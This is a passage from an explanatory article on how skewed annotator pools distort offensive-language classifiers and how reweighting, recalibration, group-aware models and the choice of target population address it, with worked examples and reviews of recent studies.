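| Public, majority of five votes | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Public, every vote | 0.70 | 0.00 + 0.10 | 0.00 |

(The sum in the last row is the classifier's distance from the public, which is zero, plus the public's distance from the pool.)

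The classifier trained on the pool's majority labels is closer to the public than the one trained on the pool's separate votes, but only because the exaggeration from majority voting happens to nearly cancel the skew. If 70% of younger adults and 30% of older adults found a comment offensive, the pool label rate would still be 0.60 and the population label rate would be 0.50. The classifier trained on majority labels would then be off by 0.18, and the one trained on separate votes by 0.10.

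The classifier trained on every vote from the pool already fits that pool exactly, so recalibrating it on more of the pool's votes, with either a temperature or a flexible map, would leave its output at 0.60. A model of the crowd built from the same annotators would also predict 0.60, so comparing the two predictions would give the classifier no reason to abstain. Its probability would still be 0.10 too low for the public.

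## Can reweighting the annotators restore calibration?

Yes, to the extent that the error comes from groups having the wrong shares in the pool. Pollsters have the same problem when too few young people answer a survey, and they deal with it by counting the answers of the young people they did reach more heavily. The basic method, post-stratification, sorts people into groups and gives everyone in group *s* the weight

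*w*ₛ = *P*ₛ / *S*ₛ

where *P*ₛ is the group's share of the population and *S*ₛ is its share of the sample, here the annotator pool. In the earlier example, older adults make up half of the public but a quarter of the pool, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2, and each younger adult gets 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. With label rates of 90% and 50% in the two groups, weighting raises the pool's rate from 0.60 to 0.25 × 2 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.70. That is the population label rate, provided that each group's annotators vote like the rest of their group.

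A developer can weight on several traits at once by treating each combination as a separate group, but the number of groups grows quickly. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) combined sex, six age groups and Korea's 17 provinces into 204 groups. Their million computer-generated profiles left no group empty, but the 917 people who labelled the tweets behind the simulation would average four or five per group. Raking avoids these small groups by adjusting the weights to match the population on one trait, then on the next, and repeating until all the traits fit. It needs only the population totals for each trait, but it doesn't guarantee that the combinations match.

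### Copying votes with PAIR

Eckman and colleagues designed PAIR to build such weights into a training set. It computes each annotator's weight, multiplies all the weights by a constant *K*, and rounds the results to whole numbers, which determine how often each vote appears in the training data. Multiplying by *K* doesn't affect the balance between groups, because only the ratios of the weights matter. This is how it worked in the simulation:

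| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of the population | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Weight × *K*, with *K* = 4/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Extra copies of each vote | 0 | 1 |
| Votes per tweet, before and after | 6, 6 | 3, 6 |

If 30% of type A and 70% of type B annotators would call a tweet offensive, copying raises the expected share of "offensive" votes from 0.433 to 0.50. In the simulation, copying brought the calibration error for offensive language back to about the level obtained with the representative pool.

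The weights are rarely whole numbers. With a pool that is 60% A and 40% B, they are 0.83 and 1.25. Both round to 1, so PAIR would copy nothing. With *K* = 1.2 they become 1 and 1.5, and rounding the second up to 2 gives type B 57% of the votes instead of 50%. With *K* = 2.4 they become exactly 2 and 3, but every ten votes turn into 24 training examples. A larger *K* reduces the rounding error but slows training.

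### Weighting the training loss instead

A developer can avoid rounding by leaving the votes as they are and multiplying each vote's penalty by its weight:

−*w* [*y* log *q* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*)]

The total penalty for a comment is then lowest when the output *q* equals the weighted share of "offensive" votes. A vote with weight 2 adds the same penalty as two copies of that vote, so weighting and copying have the same target when the weights are whole numbers. Eckman and colleagues mention weighted training as an alternative but tested only copying.

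The methods can still produce slightly different networks, because copying lengthens each pass through the data. In the simulation, the adjusted set had 24,000 training votes and the two-thirds-A set had 18,000, so the network took a third more training steps on the adjusted set. Those extra steps can't explain the better calibration, because models trained on the three-quarters-A set, which also had 24,000 votes, were badly calibrated.

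Weighted soft labels need more care because they can still underrepresent a group when every comment counts equally in training. Suppose type B makes up a quarter of the pool and half of the population, and five randomly chosen annotators vote on each comment. About 24% of comments will have no B vote. If the developer turns each comment's weighted votes into a share and gives every comment equal importance in training, type B's average influence is 43% instead of 50%. Comments that 30% of A and 70% of B find offensive would get an average label of 0.47. Giving every vote its own weight in training produces the correct 0.50, because comments with several B votes then count for more than comments with none.

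Even separate weights work only if the groups labelled similar comments. If type B annotators labelled mostly sports comments, giving them more weight would do little to correct the probabilities for political comments.

### The price in variance

Votes with unequal weights contain less information than the same number of equally weighted votes. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the effective sample size:

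*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

For six votes with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2, this is (6 + 6)² / (6 × 1 + 3 × 4) = 144/18 = 8. The nine votes are worth eight from a representative pool, even though PAIR turns them into twelve training examples.

On a single comment, the added random error almost cancels the benefit of weighting. For the 30–70 comment, weighting removes an error of 6.7 points but raises the standard error of the nine-vote average from 15.3 to 16.2 points. Weighting is still worthwhile because training averages over many similar comments, which reduces the random error but would not have removed the 6.7-point error.

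Reweighting shrinks the effective sample size much more when a group is rare in the annotator pool. The table applies Kish's formula to people aged 65 and over, who make up 22% of American adults.

| Share of the pool aged 65 or over | Weight of each older annotator | What 1,000 annotators are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.5 | 870 |
| 22% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 11% | 2 | 890 |
| 3% | 7.3 | 446 |
| 1% | 22 | 183 |

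The 3% row matches the MTurk raters in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Thirty older people in a pool of 1,000 would carry 22% of the total weight, so a few unusually strict ones could noticeably change the result. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) stresses that having too few people from a group reduces a pool's value far more than having too many. In the table, the pool keeps 45% of its value when the group is 19 points too small and 87% when it is 19 points too large.

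Capping the largest weights reduces the loss of effective sample size. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* by Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describes the resulting bias as small, but its size depends on the cap. If the developer capped the weight of 7.3 at 4, the 1,000 annotators would be worth about 730, but older people's share of the influence would fall from 22% to 13%.

### When weights can't be computed or don't work

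If a group has no annotators, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The developer can merge it with a neighbouring group, for instance by letting people in their fifties stand in for those over 65, but this assumes that the two groups would vote alike. The effective sample size doesn't reflect the missing group, because the formula includes only people in the pool.

For most existing datasets, outsiders can't compute weights because they don't know who the annotators were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. For 90% of the tasks, the papers described how annotators were recruited, but they often left out demographics. For the 72 tasks that the researchers checked by hand, no paper reported the annotators' political orientation. Some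 developers may have collected demographics without publishing them.

A developer also needs the matching figures for the target population. For a country's adults, the choice between official sources probably matters little. Song and Hong compared the same profiles with two Korean sources and found that no group's share could differ from the resident register by more than 1.81 percentage points, or from the census of Korean nationals by more than 0.56. But there may be no official figures for the members of a forum, in which case the developer would have to survey them.

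Weights also depend on annotators telling the truth about themselves. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that the usual weighting methods assume accurate answers, although online opt-in surveys contain significant errors. When a group is rare, even a small rate of false answers can account for much of its apparent membership. If 3% of a pool is over 65 and 2% of the younger annotators falsely say they are, about 39% of the apparent older group is actually younger. Weighting that group to 22% of the total would then give genuine older people only 13% of the influence.

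Finally, no demographic weight removes within-group selection. Polls give some idea of how large that part of the gap can be.

### What weighting does for polls

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Mercer, Lau and Kennedy used more than 30,000 interviews from three commercial online panels. They compared the answers to 24 questions with figures from high-quality government surveys. Before weighting, the panels were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best weighting method reduced this to about 6 points, removing only about 30% of the bias.

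The choice of traits to weight by mattered more than the statistical method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics removed a further 1.4 points of error, which implies that demographics alone removed only about one. More complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The extra traits helped most on questions related to them. On political engagement, where the error was 22.3 points, weighting by demographics alone removed 2.9 points, while including the political traits removed 11.7. On personal finances, the political traits made the estimates slightly worse. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 made almost no difference to accuracy.

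This comparison may understate how well demographic weighting works. The panels had already used quotas to get a suitable demographic mix, so weighting had less to correct than it would in a typical pool of crowdworkers. But Song and Hong cite a similar result from a Korean simulation of election polls, in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias.

For offensive language, the counterpart of a political trait might be how important religion is to someone, whether they have been a target of abuse, or what they believe about racism. Beliefs about racism mattered much more than race for the ratings of anti-Black posts that Sap and colleagues collected. A developer who weights only by age, sex and race may therefore get the full increase in variance from weighting but remove little of the error.

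### Weighting the test votes

Developers can also apply weights when they test a model. Oh and colleagues examined both uses with data from a US government health survey that deliberately includes extra older people. They used age and body mass index to predict who had diabetes, and scored the models by ROC-AUC.

Weighting the test data raised one model's score from 0.743 to 0.775 without any change to the model. Weighting the training data had a smaller and less consistent effect. In one experiment it raised the weighted test score from 0.809 to 0.830, but the margins of error overlapped. In cross-validation, which tests a model on people it wasn't trained on, it lowered the score from 0.768 to 0.763. Oh and colleagues conclude that a developer who can weight only one of the two should weight the test data.

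That ranking doesn't carry over to subjective labels. The diabetes models had each person's age as an input, so they could learn the risk at each age even from a sample with too many older people. A text classifier's input doesn't include who voted. A different mix of annotators changes the correct output for every comment on which the groups disagree, and weighting only the test data would leave the classifier's outputs unchanged. ROC-AUC also doesn't measure calibration.

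The advice to weight the test still applies to subjective labels, where an unweighted test can make the worse model look better. Suppose the label rate is 0.40 in the pool and 0.50 in the population. A test on unweighted votes from the pool would make a classifier that outputs 0.40 look perfectly calibrated and one that has been corrected to 0.50 look ten points too high, so the developer would discard the correction even though it worked.

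### Recruiting a balanced pool

A developer who hasn't yet collected labels can recruit annotators in the right proportions, so that every vote counts in full. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, describes a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. In India, men made up 69% of all its annotators, but 54% of a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

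Dropping surplus annotators to balance an existing pool usually wastes data. If an item has six votes from group A and three from group B, dropping three A votes leaves six votes, while weighting all nine so that the groups count equally gives an effective sample size of eight.

Recruiting a pool that matches the population on each trait separately is much easier than recruiting one that matches it on combinations of traits. Hadfield and Konya score samples from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every group's share of the sample equals its share of the population. In an online survey with about 1,000 people per round from 50 to 70 countries, the average score was 0.99 for gender but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. With so many combinations, even an ideal sample of 1,000 would score only about 0.79.

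Quotas don't remove within-group selection either. The panels that Mercer, Lau and Kennedy studied had demographic quotas and were still off by 8.4 points. Inviting people at random from the whole population would reach some who would never join a panel or a site like MTurk, but it would cost more, and many would decline.

### Recalibrating on a small representative set

A developer who already has a classifier can correct its outputs with new votes from the target population, without changing its training data. Suppose randomly chosen members of the public vote on comments to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.40, and half of the votes are "offensive". The raw score (log-odds) is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 for a probability of 0.40 and 0 for a probability of 0.50, so the correction adds 0.405 to every raw score.

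With 1,000 voters, one vote each, the corrected output for these comments would usually fall between 0.47 and 0.53. With 100 voters, it would usually fall between 0.40 and 0.60, so even this few are likely to reduce the error.

An intercept changes all comments with the same score by the same amount, whereas group weights use each group's judgments of each comment. But weighting relies on the annotators being typical of their groups, which an intercept fitted to new votes from the public doesn't require. The next table compares the two on the five invented comments from earlier, with an annotator pool that is three-quarters group A. The intercept makes the average output equal the public's average label rate. In the last column, the public is five percentage points more likely to call each comment offensive than annotators from the same groups.

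| Correction | Average error, typical annotators | Average error, annotators too tolerant by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Group weights in training | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Intercept fitted to the public's votes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The two corrections work well together here because the weights remove the error caused by the disagreement between A and B, and the intercept then removes a shift that is the same for everyone. Real selection effects are unlikely to be so uniform, so the 0.01 is optimistic.

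The new votes must also represent the public. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe a set of checks used at Meta, which start by testing whether the sample represents the population before any recalibration. One check divides the difference between the sample's average and the population's by a typical standard deviation, and treats a result below 0.1 as negligible. For the share of people over 65 among the raters of Kumar and colleagues, the result is about 0.6. Other checks measure the effective sample size and test whether a few weights dominate. When the gap is too large for weighting to correct, Darmon and colleagues recommend collecting targeted labels or narrowing the population that the results are meant to describe. They faced such a gap when testing a scam classifier.

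### Language models as substitute annotators

Some researchers fill gaps in an annotator pool with labels from language models. The simplest method is to prompt a model for its own label, but it is unclear whose views that label reflects.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models from 2024 with human annotators in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models' estimated rates of agreement with different groups all lay between 46% and 55%, and the group with the higher agreement changed from one dataset to another. The models' agreement with an annotator depended far more on how much people disagreed about the text than on the annotator's group. The paper concludes that underrepresenting particular groups is not a substantial concern.

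Similar agreement rates don't show that a model can replace a missing group, however. Suppose group B is 20 points more likely than group A to call any comment toxic, and the model calls half of the comments toxic. B's members agree with the model 20 points more often than A's on those comments and 20 points less often on the rest. These differences cancel, so the model agrees equally often with both groups, even though a pool without B would call far fewer comments toxic than B would.

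*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* by Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) found one consistent difference across five datasets with 219,359 labels: two models' ratings correlated better with the average ratings of White annotators than with those of Black annotators. Part of this difference could be noise, since the datasets had fewer Black annotators and averages of few ratings are less reliable. But an analysis of individual labels, which doesn't have that problem, also found closer agreement with White annotators. Race and gender explained very little of the variation in agreement.

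A developer can instead describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) used this method to add labels for groups with few annotators. The synthetic labels matched human ones moderately well, and the best way to mix the two depended on the dataset.

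One problem with using models' answers in place of annotators' is that they vary too little. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models the profiles of 14,000 respondents to a European survey and asked them 15 of the survey's questions about attitudes. The profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the real people's. Repeated answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with similar profiles, so a hundred synthetic votes provide less information than a hundred human ones. In the extreme case, if 70% of group B would call a comment offensive, a model might say "offensive" for every member. If B is half of the public and the rate in group A is correctly estimated at 30%, the estimated population label rate would be 0.65 instead of 0.50.

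Predictions of offensiveness ratings are still far from accurate. When Wang and colleagues used prompts with demographic profiles to estimate the share of people who would call a text offensive, the best squared error was 0.128, or a typical miss of 36 percentage points. Models they trained for the task still missed by about 27 points, much more than the 10-point skew in the examples above. Adding profiles also made the models better at estimating how people in general would see a text, so some of the improvement was unrelated to differences between groups.

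*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 could estimate the average ratings of different age groups in POPQUORN. For politeness, the model's estimates were nearly as good as those that also used some human labels, but for offensiveness they were much worse. When the prompt described a person, the confidence intervals contained the group's true average only 13% of the time, and the estimate for people aged 50 and over was off by 28 percentage points.

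They then combined the model's ratings with a few human ones. The model rates every item, people rate a random sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample corrects the model's average. With about 22 ratings from people aged 50 and over, the error for that group fell from 28 points to 5.6. Choosing more raters from the groups that the model predicted worst reduced it to 5.2, but raised the average error across age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. Like an intercept, this method corrects the estimate of a group's average rating over many comments, not the estimate for any particular comment. It also needs ratings from the group itself, so it can help when there are only a few older annotators but not when there are none.

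## Is a pool that mirrors the population enough for every group?

A representative annotator pool still gives each comment only one label rate, and that rate can be wrong for every group. In the earlier example, 30% of group A and 70% of group B would call the comment offensive. If the public is half A and half B, an output of 0.50 is right for the public as a whole but 20 percentage points too high for A and 20 too low for B. Any other output would be further off for at least one of the groups.

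When the groups differ in size, most of the error falls on the smaller one. With two groups, the gap between the population label rate and a group's own rate is

(other group's share of the population) × (difference between the groups' label rates)

If B were only 6% of the public, the population label rate would be 0.32, which is 2 points too high for A and 38 points too low for B. Weighting the annotators to population shares can't fix these errors, because it is designed to produce that same population rate.

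### Calibration within each group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. The developer chooses a list of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance *α*. For every group on the list and every score *v*, the group's members who receive that score must satisfy

|average true probability − *v*| ≤ *α*

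If the list includes women as one group and people over 65 as another, the predictions must be calibrated for each. They are not guaranteed to be calibrated for women over 65 unless that group is also on the list.

A developer can reach this standard by finding a group and a score where the average is off by more than *α*, shifting those predictions to close the gap, and repeating until no such cases remain. If the average error on a set of predictions is *δ*, the shift lowers their mean squared error by *δ*², so the process must eventually end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected predictor is at least as accurate, in squared error, as the original.

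The procedure requires data that identify each case's group. In one of their examples, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan and has each applicant's details. When a text classifier predicts whether a comment is offensive, the groups are made up of the people who judge the comment, and the classifier receives no information about them. It outputs the same 0.50 for A and B, and any correction for A also changes the prediction for B. To output 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B, it needs an input that identifies whose judgment it is predicting.

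Even then, errors can cancel within a group, as they can within a bin. If 30% of A and 70% of B object to one comment, and 70% of A and 30% of B object to another, a score of 0.5 for both comments is multicalibrated for A and B, even though it is 20 points off for each group on each comment. Catching this would require narrower entries in the list, such as A's judgments of comments about religion.

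*MCGrad* (2025) reports that multicalibration has had "little to no uptake in industry" and describes a method already used in commercial systems. Many of the engineers involved struggled to say which groups to protect, so the method doesn't require a list of groups. But no method can find groups of readers if the data contain no information about readers.

### What different moderators leave visible

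A forum that makes one decision for everybody has to apply some people's standards to others. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated how changing the people who decide affects who benefits. They used 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments by 16,221 US respondents from the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Respondents had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and said whether it should stay up, should come down, or whether that depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted only "should be removed" answers, 15% of the total, as votes for removal.

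Groups differed in how readily they would remove the same comment. With age, education and politics held constant, the predicted chance of a removal vote was 33% for women and 30% for men, and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 31% for others. These figures exceed 15% because the model uses only comments that raters disagreed about. The paper reports the highest rate for Asian respondents, at 39%, followed by Black respondents at 35%, but its regression table shows a larger effect for Black respondents than for Asian respondents. Wanting a comment removed is also different from finding it toxic, since women wanted more removals than men but rated the same comments as very slightly less toxic.

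Chen and Lee ran the simulation 2,000 times for each demographic mix they chose. Each run drew a team of 20 respondents with that mix. For every comment that someone on the team had rated, the simulation picked one of those raters at random and applied that person's decision. They then used each group's own ratings to calculate how far the average toxicity of the remaining comments had fallen.

As men's share of the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. In pools with few LGB moderators, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for everyone else, and the two did not become equal until about 40% of the moderators were LGB. Black users saw a reduction of nearly 30% when Black moderators dominated the pool, but they saw the smallest reduction of any racial group in almost every other pool.

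Chen and Lee also built four realistic pools. One was representative of the US population, two matched Prolific users with and without moderating experience, and one matched Reddit's moderators, about three quarters of whom are men. The representative pool reduced toxicity by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men, while the Reddit pool reduced it by 12.1% and 15.0%. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four pools, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The reduction was 9.3% to 11.4% for LGB users and 14% to 18% for others. A representative pool narrowed most gaps, but Black and LGB users remained the least protected. The same was true under six other decision rules. When three of five moderators had to agree, Black users had a smaller reduction than White users until the pool was about 60% Black, and LGB users had a smaller reduction than others until it was about 70% LGB.

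Some of these gaps may come from the way the study measures protection. The reduction is a percentage of the toxicity a group saw at the start, and Black and LGB respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points higher than White and non-LGB respondents did. If moderation lowers average toxicity by 0.15 points for two groups, one starting at 0.95 and the other at 1.25, their reductions are 16% and 12%. That difference is about as large as the one between White and Black users. (The group that started higher is still left with more comments that it considers toxic.)

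The benefit of having moderators from one's own group is probably overstated too, because the moderator who decides on a comment also contributed to their group's toxicity score for it. Only 12% of the comments have any Hispanic rating, and fewer than 1% have two, so when a Hispanic moderator decides, the Hispanic score is usually that moderator's own rating. This may partly explain why the reduction for Hispanic users fell from 26.6% with the representative pool, which is 14% Hispanic, to about 15% with the pool of experienced moderators, which is 2% Hispanic. The other decision rules use estimated votes, but Chen and Lee adjusted those estimates to fit each group's toxicity ratings, so some of the overlap remains.

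Chen and Lee simulated removal decisions but did not train a classifier on each pool's votes, so their results can't show whether its probabilities would be calibrated for anyone. Still, when one randomly chosen member of the pool decides, the chance of removal equals the pool label rate for "should be removed", which is also what an ideal classifier trained on that pool would output. The simulation therefore suggests that a probability can be right for the public while decisions based on it serve some groups worse than others. It also uses real people, whereas Eckman and colleagues invented types A and B.

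### Adding the group to the input

A classifier that makes a separate prediction for each group doesn't have to compromise between them. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, built one called MultiCalibrated Subjective Task Learning (MC-STL). It first sorts votes into "value groups". Depending on the data, it does this by clustering the reasons annotators gave, assigning each vote to values from an established list (such as security or tradition), or using the annotators' demographics.

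The network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and learns one further vector for each group. It adds the group's vector to the text's vector and computes a probability from the sum, so the same comment can get 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B. If a vote belongs to several groups, the network averages their vectors. Training minimises

cross-entropy + *λ*₁ Σ *α*ₖ KL(*P*ₖ‖*Q*ₖ) + *λ*₂ Σ ‖*v*ₖ‖²

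The middle term penalises the gap between group *k*'s observed label rate, *P*ₖ, and its predicted rate, *Q*ₖ. The weight *α*ₖ is larger for groups whose labels differ more from everyone else's. The last term keeps the group vectors *v*ₖ small.

The penalty has a flaw, because *Q*ₖ is very nearly the share of predictions above the group's observed label rate, not the group's average probability. Suppose that rate is 0.3, and a perfectly calibrated model gives half of the comments 0.2 and the other half 0.4. The average is correct, but *Q*ₖ is 0.5, so training would penalize the model. The case for MC-STL therefore depends on its test results.

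Parappan and Henao used four collections of data:

- ValuePrism, with 218,000 judgments of about 31,000 everyday situations, each with a reason. They tested three versions of it.
- HH-RLHF, with about 169,000 choices between two chatbot answers.
- DICES-990, with 990 chatbot conversations that 60 people each rated for safety.
- DIVE, with 1,000 AI-generated images that people of different backgrounds rated for safety.

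The slope and intercept for each group come from a line fitted through the observed frequencies in ten bins of predictions. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. The table shows averages over 14 demographic groups in DICES-990 and 10 in DIVE.

| | DICES-990, slope | DICES-990, intercept | DIVE, slope | DIVE, intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
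| Trained on majority labels | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| One output per annotator, averaged | 1.11 | −0.03 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| One output per group | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MC-STL | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.06 | 0.00 |

Across all six tests, MC-STL's average slope was between 0.96 and 1.06, and its average intercept was at most 0.02. The slopes varied little between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.08 or less. Without the penalty, the slope on DICES-990 fell from 1.02 to 0.82, so the penalty seems to help despite its flaw.

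These results are the best evidence so far that one model can be calibrated for many groups of annotators at once, but they may not hold for new annotators. The researchers split DICES-990 by conversation, so the same people could appear in both the training and the test data. The dataset's five demographic traits allow 120 combinations, enough to make many annotators recognisable. In tests by Orlikowski and colleagues, most of the benefit of demographics came from such recognisable annotators. Testing on the same pool also can't reveal within-group selection.

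The model also needs the group as an input for every prediction. In the tests, each vote came with the annotator's demographics, values or reason for the vote, and a reason can reveal much of the answer. Parappan and Henao suggest asking users for their reasons or values, or using demographics where that is ethical. This could work for a personal filter. A forum that makes one decision for everyone would have to combine the predictions for each group, and averaging 0.30 and 0.70 by population share gives 0.50 again. The forum would still learn that the comment divides its readers, and could send it to a human for review.

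It could also choose other shares. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, describes jury learning, a method that predicts individual votes and lets the developer decide who sits on the jury.

### Predicting each annotator separately

Some models predict the labels of individual annotators rather than groups. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave BERT a separate output for each of the 18 people who had labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab for hate speech. The outputs share the layers that process the text, so training took only about two minutes longer than the 20.5 minutes an ordinary classifier needed. The majority of the predicted votes matched the annotators' majority label slightly better than the ordinary classifier did (an F1 of 0.595 against 0.573). The spread of the predicted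 votes also tracked disagreement among annotators better than the ordinary classifier's confidence did.

This works only if every annotator has labelled many examples. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and the emotions were rare. The new model did worse than the ordinary one on four of six emotions. With only the other 53 annotators, it did better on four of six, though the ranges of the scores overlapped. Kumar and colleagues' raters judged 20 comments each, far too few to train an output for every person.

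Xu and Jurgens describe models that learn a vector for each annotator and can handle thousands of people with few labels each. They also cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks, so even a perfect model of a person would often predict a particular vote wrongly.

Grouping like-minded annotators is a compromise between the two approaches. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters people by how often they agree, trains one output per cluster, and reports better results than either majority labels or one model per annotator. But censuses don't record these clusters, just as they don't record attitudes, so to match a population the developer would need a random sample of the public to label some of the same comments.

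None of these results shows that the separate predictions are calibrated for groups. Parappan and Henao's comparison includes a model with one output per annotator, but they averaged all its outputs, which gave every group the same probability. The model's poor slope on DIVE is therefore not a fair test of predicting individuals. Such a model also cannot make a specific prediction for a reader who has never labeled an item.

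### Whose judgment should be the target?

Suppose a comment insults the members of group B, 70% of whom find it offensive, compared with 30% of group A. The correct probability depends on the target:

| Target | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| The general public, half A and half B | 0.50 |
| The platform's users, 80% of whom belong to A | 0.38 |
| The people the comment is about, all in B | 0.70 |
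| Trained experts applying a clear written rule | Near 0 or 1 |

More data can make each of these numbers more precise, but it can't show which one to use. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness research in this field is descriptive, measuring how well models fit different groups without settling what a fair result would be.

The argument for matching the general public is that comment sections are shared spaces, so everyone should have an equal say in their rules. Chen and Lee cite research in which users saw moderation as more legitimate when the process was representative. But an equal say gives a small group little influence, even over abuse directed at its own members. About 6% of the adults in Chen and Lee's benchmark survey are LGB. If all of them changed their minds about a comment, the population label rate would move by about 6 percentage points.

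A platform's users have a more direct stake, because they read the comments and live with the decisions. Members of a gaming forum and of a support group for the bereaved could reasonably want different standards. But a platform's current users are the ones who stayed. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) quotes a common definition of a toxic comment as one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". If such comments have already driven people away, a survey of the remaining users will miss those people and make the comments look more acceptable than they were.

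Díaz and colleagues argue that experience of a problem is a form of expertise. Women, for example, face more sexual harassment online than men do, and among people who have suffered online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. They also cite a study of posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which people with ties to those communities labelled the posts very differently from trained graduate students. On this view, the votes of the people a comment is about should count for more, or be the only ones that count. Goyal and colleagues showed that the choice of raters matters in practice, since models trained on labels from LGBTQ raters gave some comments very different scores from models trained on labels from a control group.

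The people concerned don't give a single answer either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. The annotators judged 100 posts for each of three slurs. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on which posts to report as hate speech was about the same whether they were asked to assume that the author belonged to the community (0.18) or didn't (0.15). Only 21 people took part, all recruited through AI research networks, so the exact figures mean little. But the study does show that members of a targeted group can disagree, so a classifier calibrated to the group's average could still be wrong for many of them. A developer who chooses that average as the target still has to recruit a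 representative sample of the group.

The remaining option is to reject the idea of a label rate. If a platform has a written policy, one can argue, a comment either breaks it or doesn't, and annotators who disagree have misread the comment or the policy. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this the prescriptive approach and contrasts it with a descriptive one that surveys people's beliefs. The paper considers neither superior. Anyone can read and criticise a written rule, whereas a standard that emerges from thousands of private opinions is hard to inspect. The developer can also improve the labels by correcting mistakes and clarifying the rule. Majority votes make more sense under this approach too, since there is an intended answer to recover.

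Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions can reduce disagreement. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply these criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
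| Apply these criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines could therefore make a skewed pool less harmful, because annotators who nearly always agree can't differ much by group. But the experiment didn't compare demographic groups, and high agreement doesn't show whether the public would accept the rule.

Written rules also can't settle every case. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators applied written guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 314 of them, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. They settled 21 of these cases by discussion, and a third annotator alone decided the "correct" label for the other 293. Röttger and colleagues warn that the process of writing rules can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it, which moves the question of representation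 from the annotators to the people who write them.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends working out where a task lies between these extremes before deciding what to do with disagreement. Disagreement is information worth keeping if annotators have to draw on their own beliefs, but noise if they were inattentive or the instructions were unclear. A developer can easily misjudge this, because labels collected with a brief definition may appear to apply a rule when they are probably the opinions of whoever was in the pool. The annotators who received only a short definition of hate speech agreed no more than those who were asked for their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets divided their members.
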